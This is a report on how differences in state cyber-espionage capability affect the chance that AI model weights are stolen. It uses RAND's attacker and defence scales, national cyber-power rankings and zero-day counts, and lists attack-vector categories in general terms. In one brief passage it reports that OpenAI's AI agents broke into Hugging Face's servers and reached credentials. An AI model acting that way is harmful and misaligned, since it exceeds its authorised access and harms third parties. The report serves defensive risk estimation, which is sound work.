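# How differences in cyber-espionage capability between states affect the chance that an AI model is stolen

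## What does it mean to estimate a state's chance of stealing a model?

Governments have long used hackers and human agents to steal secrets from foreign companies. AI companies are attractive targets because their main product, a trained model, is a set of very large files. A foreign intelligence service that copied those files could run the model on its own computers. Intelligence services differ widely in skill and resources, so the risk depends on which state wants the model, how hard it tries and how well the company defends itself. Anyone who wants to put a number on that risk first has to define what the number refers to.

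### What a state would be taking

The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network, the kind of program current AI is built on. A leading model has so many weights that they fill terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of protecting weights.

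A state that steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To use the stolen copy, the state needs computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but RAND thinks a thief might infer that from the weights.

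A state that is behind in AI could use a theft to catch up. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. But even a state with good models of its own might want a rival's. Most people can already subscribe to the leading models, but the company sets the terms and can monitor how they are used. A state that had stolen a model would escape both the terms and the monitoring. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief could remove the safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely.

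However, a model's value to a thief falls quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. A state that needs two years to steal a particular model may therefore end up with one no better than those it could download for free.

### Theft, stolen secrets and distillation

From here on, "theft" means copying a model's complete weights without permission. News stories often also use the word for other losses, and an estimate that counts those will be much too high.

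One such loss is the theft of research secrets, such as training methods, architectures and product plans. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers one case. Secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are small and many employees need to know them. As RAND observes, an engineer can memorize an architecture, which is impossible with terabytes of weights. Secrets are also less useful to a state in a hurry, which would still need data, chips and months of training to produce its own model.

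Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, without access to the original files. Three American government agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), accuse six Chinese companies of this in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation. Distillers need many accounts and a way around the targeted company's limits on who may use its service. They need little skill at breaking into guarded networks, so differences between states in cyber-espionage capability do little to predict who will distil successfully.

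### Stating the quantity

The chance that state S steals model M is the chance that it obtains the model's full weights within time T. Readers could misunderstand each of these terms.

If a criminal group steals a model's weights and sells them to an intelligence service, it seems sensible to count that as the state obtaining them, provided everyone who compares estimates does the same. The estimate may cover one particular model or any of the best ones. A state that would be content with the flagship model of any of three companies has three sets of defences to try and needs only one to fail. Only the full weights count, because a fraction of them does not make a working model. The estimate needs to specify when the period starts as well as how long it lasts, because models become outdated quickly. It also includes thefts that nobody ever discovers.

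The claim "China might steal Claude" meets almost none of these requirements. Two analysts can usefully disagree about a more specific claim, such as "There is a 10% chance that state S copies the full weights of this lab's best model within twelve months of the end of training."

### Attempts and successes

A state's chance of stealing a model depends on two quantities that behave very differently. The attempt rate is the number of serious operations a state mounts against a given lab in a year. The success chance is the probability that one such operation ends in theft.

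In a hypothetical example, State A has one of the best intelligence services in the world, and any serious operation it mounted against a certain lab would have a 30% chance of success. But it has good models of its own and doesn't want to provoke the lab's government, so it mounts such an operation about once in ten years. State B is much less skilled, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, but it badly wants the model and tries four times a year.

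In any one year, State A has a 10% chance of trying to steal the model and a 30% chance of succeeding if it tries, so its chance of stealing the model is 3%. State B runs four operations, each with a 95% chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is 0.95^4, or about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of at least one success. (In general, with success chance p and n operations, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n.) State B is therefore about six times as likely to steal the model, although State A is six times as likely to succeed in any one attempt.

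State A would be as likely as State B to steal a model if it mounted two operations every three years, and a change of policy could bring that about in weeks. But State B would probably need years to acquire State A's skill.

A state's chance of success depends as much on the lab's defences as on the attacker's own means. Discussions of state attackers constantly mention two such means, zero-days and insiders. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so a company can install every available update and still be vulnerable. An insider is a person with legitimate access who helps the attacker, willingly or under pressure. Finding zero-days and recruiting insiders takes money, staff and patience, which states have in very unequal amounts. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal,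 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

The calculation above assumes that every operation has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier ones. In practice, earlier operations can change the odds. A lab that catches an intruder fixes the weakness the intruder used, which would lower State B's 19%, but a state that fails may still learn its way around the network, which would raise it. The attempt rate also depends on what the analyst counts as one operation. A year-long campaign can be counted as one operation with a fairly good chance of success or as four quarterly operations with poor chances. Either works, as long as the attempt rate and the success chance are based on the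 same definition of an operation.

### Probability, odds and hazard rate

Analysts express the result in several ways, and State B can serve to illustrate them.

- **Probability** is the share of cases in which the thing would happen if the same year could run many times over. For State B it is 19%.
- **Odds** are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For State B that is 0.19 divided by 0.81, or about 0.23.
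- **The hazard rate** is the chance of theft per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. For State B it is about 0.2 per year, which is roughly the attempt rate times the success chance (4 × 0.05).

The hazard rate makes it easy to change the time span. If it stays constant at h per year, the chance of a theft within T years is 1 − e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. Over three years, the chance is about 46% for State B and 9% for State A. State B's chance is then about five times State A's, down from six times over one year, even though neither state has changed. Hazard rates from different states can also be added together, as long as the states act independently. A lab that faced only these two would have a 21% chance of losing its model to at least one of them within a year.

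When the chance of theft is small, its probability, odds and hazard rate are nearly equal. For example, a 1% probability of theft within a year means odds of about 0.01 and a hazard rate of about 0.01 per year. The three diverge as the chance grows. Doubling a probability of 60% gives an impossible 120%, while odds can double without limit. A capability multiplier measures how much better or worse one state is at stealing a model than a reference state. It therefore means little unless its author specifies whether it multiplies a probability, odds or a rate.

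### The public record

Such figures can't be checked against a record of past thefts. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and that still appears to hold a year later. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level of RAND's five-level scale for defences, too low to keep out a capable state. Summaries of that story by Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, and by Faisal describe weak defences but mention no theft. Anthropic disputes how the story characterised the reviews, saying that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems.

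A leak differs from a theft in that someone who holds a legitimate copy of the weights passes it on, and anybody can then get it. RAND counts one clear leak among the most capable models of their time, and arguably a second, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Because a leak makes the weights available to every state, whatever its skill, an estimate of what a particular state could steal should leave leaks out or list them separately.

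Intruders have also broken into AI companies but have not been shown to have taken weights. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. In summer 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models for others. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and reached credentials and some internal data.

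People with existing ties to Anthropic have used one of its models without authorization. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, but that nobody took weights or breached the core networks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes what may be the same episode, in which a contractor's employee got into the model's protected environment and let colleagues in too. Their use ended when Anthropic shut them out, whereas a state with the weights could keep using the model indefinitely.

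These incidents suggest that quite small groups, let alone states, can get some kind of foothold at an AI company. They should not be counted as near misses, though, because a thief would still have to copy out terabytes of data, and RAND expects the size of the files to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. The absence of a known theft is harder to interpret, since a competent thief would try to hide the theft. In any case, an analyst cannot infer a state's chance of stealing a model from its track record, and has to estimate how often the state tries and how likely an attempt is to succeed, using separate evidence for each.

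### Who needs the number

Security teams at the labs need this estimate to decide which attackers to plan for. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official whose views Mehta reports, says better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can access, and these measures could slow the development of models. A lab has reason to accept slower development if most of its risk comes from a few highly skilled states, but less disruptive measures may remove most of the risk if it comes mainly from frequent, clumsy attempts. For this decision, the total risk across all states matters more than which state is responsible.

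Governments have to decide how much classified intelligence to share with the labs and whether to impose security requirements on them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks they should impose them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers lack governments' access to such intelligence, so a lab probably knows especially little about the attempt rate. Governments can also influence that rate through threats or diplomacy, while a lab can do little more than lower the success chance. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years, so decisions about such spending have to come early and should be based on an estimate of what states will be able to do when the work is finished. Officials planning for emergencies also need to consider the aftermath of a theft. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how ready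 the US government is for AI-related threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals a powerful model's weights from an American developer.

Forecasters who write scenarios of competition between states have to decide whether and when a state that is behind gets hold of the leader's model. A twelve-month lead means much less if a rival has an even chance of copying the model in month three. It also matters a lot which state steals the model, because running many copies at once takes large data centres.

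## How does RAND's five-step scale describe state attackers?

A state's chance of stealing a model depends on how much effort it puts into the operation. Analysts often describe that effort with a scale from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which differ in the people, time, money and infrastructure behind an attack.

### The five levels

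| Level | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
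| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

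The labels are only examples, so the definition takes precedence where the two disagree. Each definition sets the upper limit of its level, so an operation is OC4 if it exceeds OC3 but is no stronger than what 100 such people could do in a year with $10 million.

An OC4 team includes hackers and specialists in human sources and physical operations. Its government can give it legal cover and intercept communications for it. RAND puts many of the world's intelligence agencies at this level, and thinks the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. A hundred full-sized OC4 operations would occupy 10,000 people and cost $1 billion.

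RAND's "100 times a year" seems to apply to each top state separately, but Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, restates it as over 100 operations a year globally. An attempt rate based on RAND's wording could therefore be several times higher than one based on Dean's. The per-state reading fits better with a *Washington Post* report that RAND cites, which counted 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies alone in 2011, although many of those may have been smaller than OC4.

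A single OC5 operation can cost as much as those hundred OC4 operations together. RAND reserves the level for the operations that the most capable states care about most. According to RAND, even these states run OC5 operations infrequently, with dedicated teams that do research tailored to each target.

The budgets cover only the operation itself. A service that has spent decades finding zero-days and building networks of agents can reuse them, so its next operation costs far less than it would cost a newcomer. For this reason, RAND warns against estimating feasibility from the full cost of an attack. Two states that each spend $5 million on an operation against a lab may therefore have very different chances of success.

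RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade defences by the attacks they can stop. An SL1 system can probably stop OC1 operations, an SL2 system most OC2 operations, an SL3 system OC3 operations, and an SL4 system most OC4 operations. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which it considered unattainable in 2024, saying only that one could plausibly claim that such a system would stop most OC5 operations.

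Dean counts a lab as meeting a level only if it has at least a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt at the matching OC level to steal its weights in under two months. RAND uses the word "probably" and gives no percentage.

### Where the scores came from

To work out what attackers at each level can do, RAND first listed the ways in which someone might get closer to a model's weights. It found 38 of these "attack vectors" and sorted them into nine groups:

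- running unauthorised code
- abusing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees

RAND listed an attack vector if it found a real case of its use, or if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it was new but likely. It also included a few advanced vectors because several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

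Fourteen of the 32 experts RAND interviewed were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments' national security agencies and six in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for attackers at each OC level. It then showed them the tentative scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores. The published scores are RAND's judgement of where opinion centred, not a calculated average. RAND overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

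Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are RAND's scores for six of the vectors:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
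| Having zero-days available at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching networks with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

OC4 and OC5 have the same score on 14 of the 38 vectors, differ by one point on 18, and differ by two points on six: getting an agent hired, gaining leverage over the organisation, obtaining access that the organisation itself approves, evading physical access controls, armed break-ins, and reaching isolated networks. If the scores are right, the extra effort in an OC5 operation makes the most difference in old-fashioned espionage, not in ordinary hacking over the internet.

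This is partly because RAND asked its experts to score hypothetical attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, which an OC4 team can already hack easily. The top score also covers everything from just over 80% to certainty. OC5 hackers may well have a bigger advantage over OC4 hackers against a company that is harder to break into.

### What the scores can't be used for

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker was still far from getting them, so the scores are not chances of theft. A real operation usually combines several attacks.

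Multiplying the chances of success at each step does not reliably give the chance that a whole theft succeeds. If a theft takes three steps and each scores 4, meaning a 60% to 80% chance of success, multiplying gives 22% to 51%. The true figure may be higher, because an attacker who fails at one step can often try another route. The scores also already allow for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks that a step requires, so multiplying them counts some difficulties twice. However, the true figure would be lower if the calculation left out a step.

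The scores also mix ability with willingness. RAND asked how likely it was that the weakness existed, that the attacker could exploit it, and that the attacker would go ahead despite the costs and risks. Military takeover of a site scores only 2 even for OC5, presumably because the world's strongest states would be reluctant to try it, not because they lack the soldiers. An analyst who estimates the attempt rate separately needs to avoid counting that reluctance twice.

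Each score describes whichever attacker within the level is best at that particular attack. One country may be best at bribery and another at finding zero-days, so the OC4 column as a whole describes a composite attacker that is probably stronger than any real OC4 team.

RAND used the scores to decide which protections belong at which security level. A vector that scores above 1 for OC3 but not for OC2 first requires protection at SL3. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and at least 2 for OC4, so a company could ignore them only if it was planning for criminals and disgruntled employees but not for states.

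### How far the experts agreed

The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. This makes it harder to compare states, because RAND places them at those two upper levels. The published table gives only one score per cell, so it does not show how much the experts disagreed about each score.

The experts disagreed relatively little about ordinary hacking, but a lot about physical intrusion, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual routes to data, and especially about direct access to zero-days at scale. They therefore disagreed most about many of the attacks that most separate OC5 from OC4. Most of them agreed that nobody could be very sure about attacks specific to AI.

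They were just as divided about defences against states. Some thought the measures RAND proposes for SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Even the best intelligence service would have a poor chance of stealing a model from an SL3 lab if the first group is right, but a good chance against any lab if the second is.

Secrecy probably explains part of the disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. People who have seen classified cases therefore have different evidence from people who have read only public reports, which makes it hard for either group to persuade the other. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected operations will be too low for advanced attackers, and it thinks its own scores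 may also be too low.

### A state as a mix of operations

RAND's scale grades operations, not countries. RAND puts a skilled hacker group at OC2 when it attacks at random and at OC3 when it concentrates on one victim. Similarly, an intelligence service might run one OC5 operation against a rival's military, dozens of OC4 operations against ministries and companies, and many more at lower levels. A lab that hears its country called "an OC5 state" therefore learns only what the country could do if it cared enough.

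A more useful method is to list the operations the state is likely to run against the lab and give each kind its own chance of success. Suppose that against a particular lab an OC4 operation succeeds 5% of the time, as Dean's standard would allow, and an OC5 operation 40% of the time, an invented figure. A state that runs four OC4 operations in a year then has the same chance of stealing the model as State B in the earlier example, 18.5% before rounding. If it adds one OC5 operation, the lab keeps its weights safe only if all five fail. The chance of that is 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 49%, so the state's chance of theft rises to 51%.

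In general, if a state runs n₄ operations with success chance p₄ and n₅ operations with success chance p₅, its chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p₄)^n₄ × (1 − p₅)^n₅

As before, this holds only if the outcomes are independent. If a state also hires criminals for OC3 operations, the product needs one more factor of the same form.

With these numbers, ten OC4 operations are about as likely to succeed at least once as a single OC5 operation, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, which is also about 0.6. A state that can't mount an OC5 operation could in principle repeat OC4 operations instead. Ten would cost at most $100 million, a tenth of the OC5 maximum, but if they all targeted the same company, the company would have ten chances to notice.

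Even for a state that can mount OC5 operations, the main uncertainty is whether it would use one against this lab. It can run only a handful, and it has other governments and armies to spy on. If there is a 10% chance that it uses one against the lab this year, its total chance of stealing the model rises from 18.5% to only 22%. If there is a 50% chance, the total rises to 35%. An analyst who knows the state's capability but not its priorities could defend any figure between 18.5% and 51%.

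An OC5 operation takes years, so a state that began one on the day a model finished training would probably be too late to steal it within twelve months. It makes more sense for the state to target a company rather than a particular model, spend years gaining access, and then take the best model it finds. An estimate for the coming year should therefore count the OC5 operations likely to reach their goal in that year, including those that began long before. The same applies to year-long OC4 operations, though an error in counting those matters less.

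### What a single line leaves out

By definition, attackers at each level can do everything that attackers at lower levels can do. RAND acknowledges that this reduces funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to a single scale. Real intelligence services are likely to be better at some kinds of attack than others. For example, a state with a large diaspora and a ruthless security service might be excellent at recruiting a target's employees but mediocre at finding zero-days, so neither OC3 nor OC5 would describe it.

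RAND puts insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, at OC3 alongside criminal gangs because defending against them takes a comparable level of investment. The researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a gang but far better access. Grouping them is reasonable for a security team, but it is little help in comparing their abilities.

An older scale rates attackers separately on several attributes of commitment and resources, such as the number of technical staff and the level of cyber knowledge. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, developed it to assess threats to federal agencies, and Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Cyber Threat Metrics*. It has eight levels, with 1 the most dangerous. Mateski and colleagues argue that labels like "nation states" reinforce preconceptions about attackers' motives and resources and obscure their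 actual abilities.

But an analyst who uses the Sandia matrix also has to choose the single level with the most similar profile. RAND's table works a little better because an analyst can take scores from different columns. For the uneven state above, they might take the OC5 score of 5 for getting an agent hired and the OC3 score of 2 for zero-days at scale. RAND encourages readers to adapt any levels that don't fit the attackers they have in mind.

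The scale also has no step between OC4 and OC5, although the number of people rises tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. An operation with 300 people and $100 million is too big for OC4, so it has to count as OC5, together with operations that cost ten times as much. A leading state might spend that amount on a lab that is important but not among its top priorities, or a second-rank state might spend it on its most important target.

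The scale doesn't indicate how likely an operation between OC4 and OC5 is to succeed. If the chance of success is 5% at OC4 and 40% at OC5, a simple average gives 22.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which suits a scale whose steps are multiples, gives about 16%. An analyst who picks the nearer level could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

The numbers 1 to 5 are also only ranks, so they don't show how many times more capable an OC4 operation is than an OC2 operation. Mateski and colleagues point out that even the weakest attacker can sometimes achieve what the strongest can, through an unprotected flaw or good timing, so an attacker at a low level still has some chance of success.

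RAND assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A lab would find it much harder to defend itself than the scores suggest if its country's intelligence services used state power against domestic companies. The scores are also judgements from 2024, and RAND marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks.

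RAND does not assign countries to levels. It mentions the size of American, Chinese and North Korean cyber forces to show the scale of state activity, but does not say which states could mount an OC5 operation or how many OC4 operations each state could run. An analyst has to work out both from other evidence.

### The same scale for research secrets

In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to the theft of research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) leaves OC1 to OC5 unchanged and adds a second set of defence levels, called "insight security levels", to the original set for weights. A lab can be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets, so "SL3" is now ambiguous unless it is clear which set is meant.

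Twenty experts took part, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They considered 44 attack vectors, six of them new, such as drawing secrets out of employees in conversation and watching a screen over someone's shoulder. Because secrets are so compact, attacks that would be only a small step towards stealing weights can be enough on their own. Dean, who had made a similar split between weights and secrets in 2025, compares leaking a kilobyte of secrets in a month with copying out two terabytes of weights. (Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but the figures imply about two billion.)

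The experts rated several ways of stealing secrets as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including using exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees and social engineering. These methods work mainly because the company or its staff make mistakes. A state with a weak intelligence service may therefore be much closer to the most capable states at stealing secrets than at stealing weights, and a past theft of secrets is poor evidence that a state could steal a model.

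Experts in the study disagreed about the strongest attackers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the split as following professional background. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. The choice of experts could therefore shift an estimate of what an OC5 operation can do, even before anyone has looked at a particular state.

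## What evidence is there that countries differ in cyber-espionage capability?

RAND grades operations and leaves readers to judge which countries can carry them out. The public evidence on this consists of rankings of national "cyber power" and records of operations that governments and security companies have caught. Nearly all of it suggests that states differ widely in capability. But what an analyst counts heavily affects how large the gaps look and, for some pairs of countries, which one ranks higher.

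### The Belfer index

The most detailed ranking is *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), from Harvard University's Belfer Center. It scores 30 states on how they use cyber means to pursue eight national objectives. This second edition still appears to be the latest.

The objectives range from watching domestic groups to shaping international technical standards, and only two are closely related to the theft of an AI model. One is collecting foreign intelligence for national security, which Voo and colleagues limit to national secrets, excluding commercially sensitive information. The other is building up the state's own technology industry, and a stolen model would mostly count towards this one. It includes industrial espionage but also lawful investment in research and training, so a state can score well on it without stealing anything.

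Voo and colleagues measure capability with 29 indicators. These include the size of the military's cyber staff, but also privacy laws, social media use and a ranking of "soft power". They rescale every indicator so that the weakest of the 30 states gets the bottom score and the strongest gets the top one. For each objective they average the relevant indicators and multiply the result by a score for intent, meaning how much the state seems to want that objective. Then they add up the eight products:

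score = C₁I₁ + C₂I₂ + … + C₈I₈

C is the average capability for an objective, and I is the intent, a number between 0 and 1. A state with a capability of 80 and an intent of 0.3 gets 24 points for an objective, as does a state with a capability of 40 and an intent of 0.6.

The United States, China and Russia lead the overall ranking. For intelligence collection, however, Russia drops to 10th, while Israel rises from 19th overall to 6th. Iran falls from 10th overall to 18th for intelligence collection, and North Korea from 14th to 25th. For commercial gain, China ranks 1st, Russia 3rd, Iran 10th, Israel 17th and North Korea 21st.

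Intent explains many of these jumps. For commercial gain, Russia ranks 15th on capability but second on intent, behind China. The intent scores are based partly on published strategies and official statements, which leads to some odd results. For foreign intelligence, Spain ranks first of the 30 states on intent and China ranks 15th.

An analyst who estimates the attempt rate separately should use the capability scores that exclude intent, because including it would count a state's motives twice. The top five for intelligence-collection capability are the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Israel. Russia is 8th, Malaysia 12th, Iran 25th and North Korea 29th, though few professional network defenders would rank Malaysia so far above North Korea.

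### The three tiers

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, sorted 15 states into three tiers in *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), relying mainly on expert judgement. It assessed each state in seven categories, including strategy, core cyber-intelligence capability and the security of the state's own networks. States in the top tier have world-leading strengths in every category, and those in the second tier have them in some. States in the third tier have strengths or potential strengths in some categories but serious weaknesses in others.

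Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* lists only the United States in the first tier of cyber capability. The second tier contains Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom. The third contains India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea and Vietnam.

IISS judged that Iran lacked the resources, talent and infrastructure for sophisticated offensive work, though it had used simpler techniques widely and with some success. IISS called North Korea's techniques "relatively basic", but NK News reported at the time that experts thought this underestimated the country's hackers. According to Defense.info's *North Korea's Cyber Arsenal*, the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute ranked North Korea 7th in cyber capabilities, ahead of Japan, in its 2024 index of power in Asia. But Belfer ranks Japan 22 places above North Korea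 on capability for intelligence.

The *Financial Times* summarized the IISS study as showing that China was at least a decade behind the United States. In *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, Beecroft (2021) warned against taking comfort from that. Even if the estimate was right in 2021, it describes a lag across a whole national digital economy, and a country's intelligence service can be much more advanced than its digital economy.

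A later IISS volume covers other countries and, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, counts Germany and the Netherlands among the world leaders. In October 2024, IISS also released a trial version of its Cyber Power Matrix. *Redefining state influence in cyberspace* (Naicker, 2024) describes the matrix as an online platform that covers state activity in cyberspace since 2001. It may help an analyst find past operations, but it doesn't measure how skilled each state is.

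### Why a score can't serve as a multiplier

A score of 40 for one state and 20 for another does not mean that the first is twice as likely to succeed against a lab, because the scoring does not preserve ratios. Voo and colleagues rescale values by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the range. If three states had 1,000, 3,000 and 11,000 military hackers, their scores would be 0, 0.2 and 1. The largest force would have 3.7 times as many people as the middle one but five times the score. If the analyst then dropped the smallest state from the list, the middle state's score would fall to 0, even though its number of hackers had not changed.

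Ranks and tiers contain even less information. The gap between 1st and 2nd place could be larger than the gap between 2nd and 20th, and a third-tier state is not necessarily a third as capable as a first-tier one.

Both studies also assess countries on a broad range of factors, some of which do not affect their ability to steal a model. Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th in the Belfer index between 2020 and 2022 because its intent scores increased for defence, commerce, destructive operations and international norms. Its capability ranking did not improve. North Korea ranks last of the 30 countries for strengthening its own defences, but weak defences would not stop it from stealing from others. IISS thought Russia would need better security at home and a larger share of the global digital market to reach the first tier, but neither would help a Russian team operating inside an AI company's network.

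Voo and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking tends to place secretive states too low, and they suspect China, Israel, Iran and North Korea in particular of hiding their capabilities. They estimated missing data, for example from states of similar size and wealth. Ten indicators needed such estimates, and North Korea had no usable figure for any of them, including the number of military cyber staff. A state's score can also rise when its operations are exposed. Russia overtook the United Kingdom in 2022 largely because more of its operations had become public.

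Most importantly for estimating theft, Voo and colleagues do not measure how technically sophisticated a state's operations are, and they judge that public data do not allow it. In their 2020 edition, a crude attack counted as much as a sophisticated one. The rankings are therefore useful mainly as a check on an analyst's own estimate, which is probably wrong if it puts Egypt above the United Kingdom.

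### Zero-days by country

Records of actual operations at least provide counts, and because a count has a true zero, dividing one country's figure by another's gives a meaningful ratio. The best-known counts come from Google, which publishes an annual review of the zero-days that attackers are known to have used and attributes some of them to particular governments.

China has had the most exploited zero-days attributed to it, or tied for the most, in every recent year. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* attributes 12 to China for that year, up from seven in 2022. For 2024, CPO Magazine reports five each for China and North Korea, three for Russia and one for South Korea. For 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least ten to China and none to North Korea.

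The ratio of China's count to North Korea's was therefore 1 in 2024 and infinite in 2025. North Korea's hackers almost certainly did not lose all their ability in a year. Adding the two years gives 15 to 5, a ratio of 3, but such small counts vary a lot by chance. Even if Google had detected every zero-day and each was an independent event, the 95% range for the underlying ratio would run from about 1 to about 10. A single attack often uses several zero-days, so the events are not independent and the true range is wider.

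The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. Google linked 15 of those to state espionage groups, at most five of them to groups from states other than China, including Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, which both Belfer and IISS rank first, had none in the 2024 breakdown, so the measure, taken literally, would put its capability at zero.

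The counts also don't measure how many operations a state carries out. Charrier and colleagues think Chinese groups increasingly share their exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, so one zero-day may be used in many operations. Other zero-days may be kept unused in an intelligence service's stockpile. And a state that can get in with a stolen password has no reason to use a zero-day.

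The type of product a zero-day affects matters as much as the number of zero-days. Chinese groups concentrate on security appliances and "edge devices", such as routers that connect a company's network to the internet. Most of these can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders. A lab would worry more about five flaws in these devices than about ten in mobile phones, though attackers can use a phone to spy on an employee.

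A state can also buy zero-days. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors and their customers (18) than to state espionage groups. These vendors have mostly sold ways into phones and browsers, so a rich state with few hackers of its own can narrow the gap much more easily in spying on individuals than in breaking into company networks.

### Speed of intrusion

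CrowdStrike, an American security company, directly compared countries in its 2019 *Global Threat Report* by measuring "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine they compromise to another on the same network. In 2018, it averaged about 19 minutes for Russian groups, 2 hours 20 minutes for North Korean ones, 4 hours for Chinese ones, 5 hours 9 minutes for Iranian ones and 9 hours 42 minutes for criminals.

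These figures make Russia about 7 times as fast as North Korea, 13 times as fast as China and 16 times as fast as Iran. However, they are from 2018 and are now out of date. By 2024, CrowdStrike's average time for criminal groups had fallen to 48 minutes, which is shorter than the 2018 time for every state listed except Russia.

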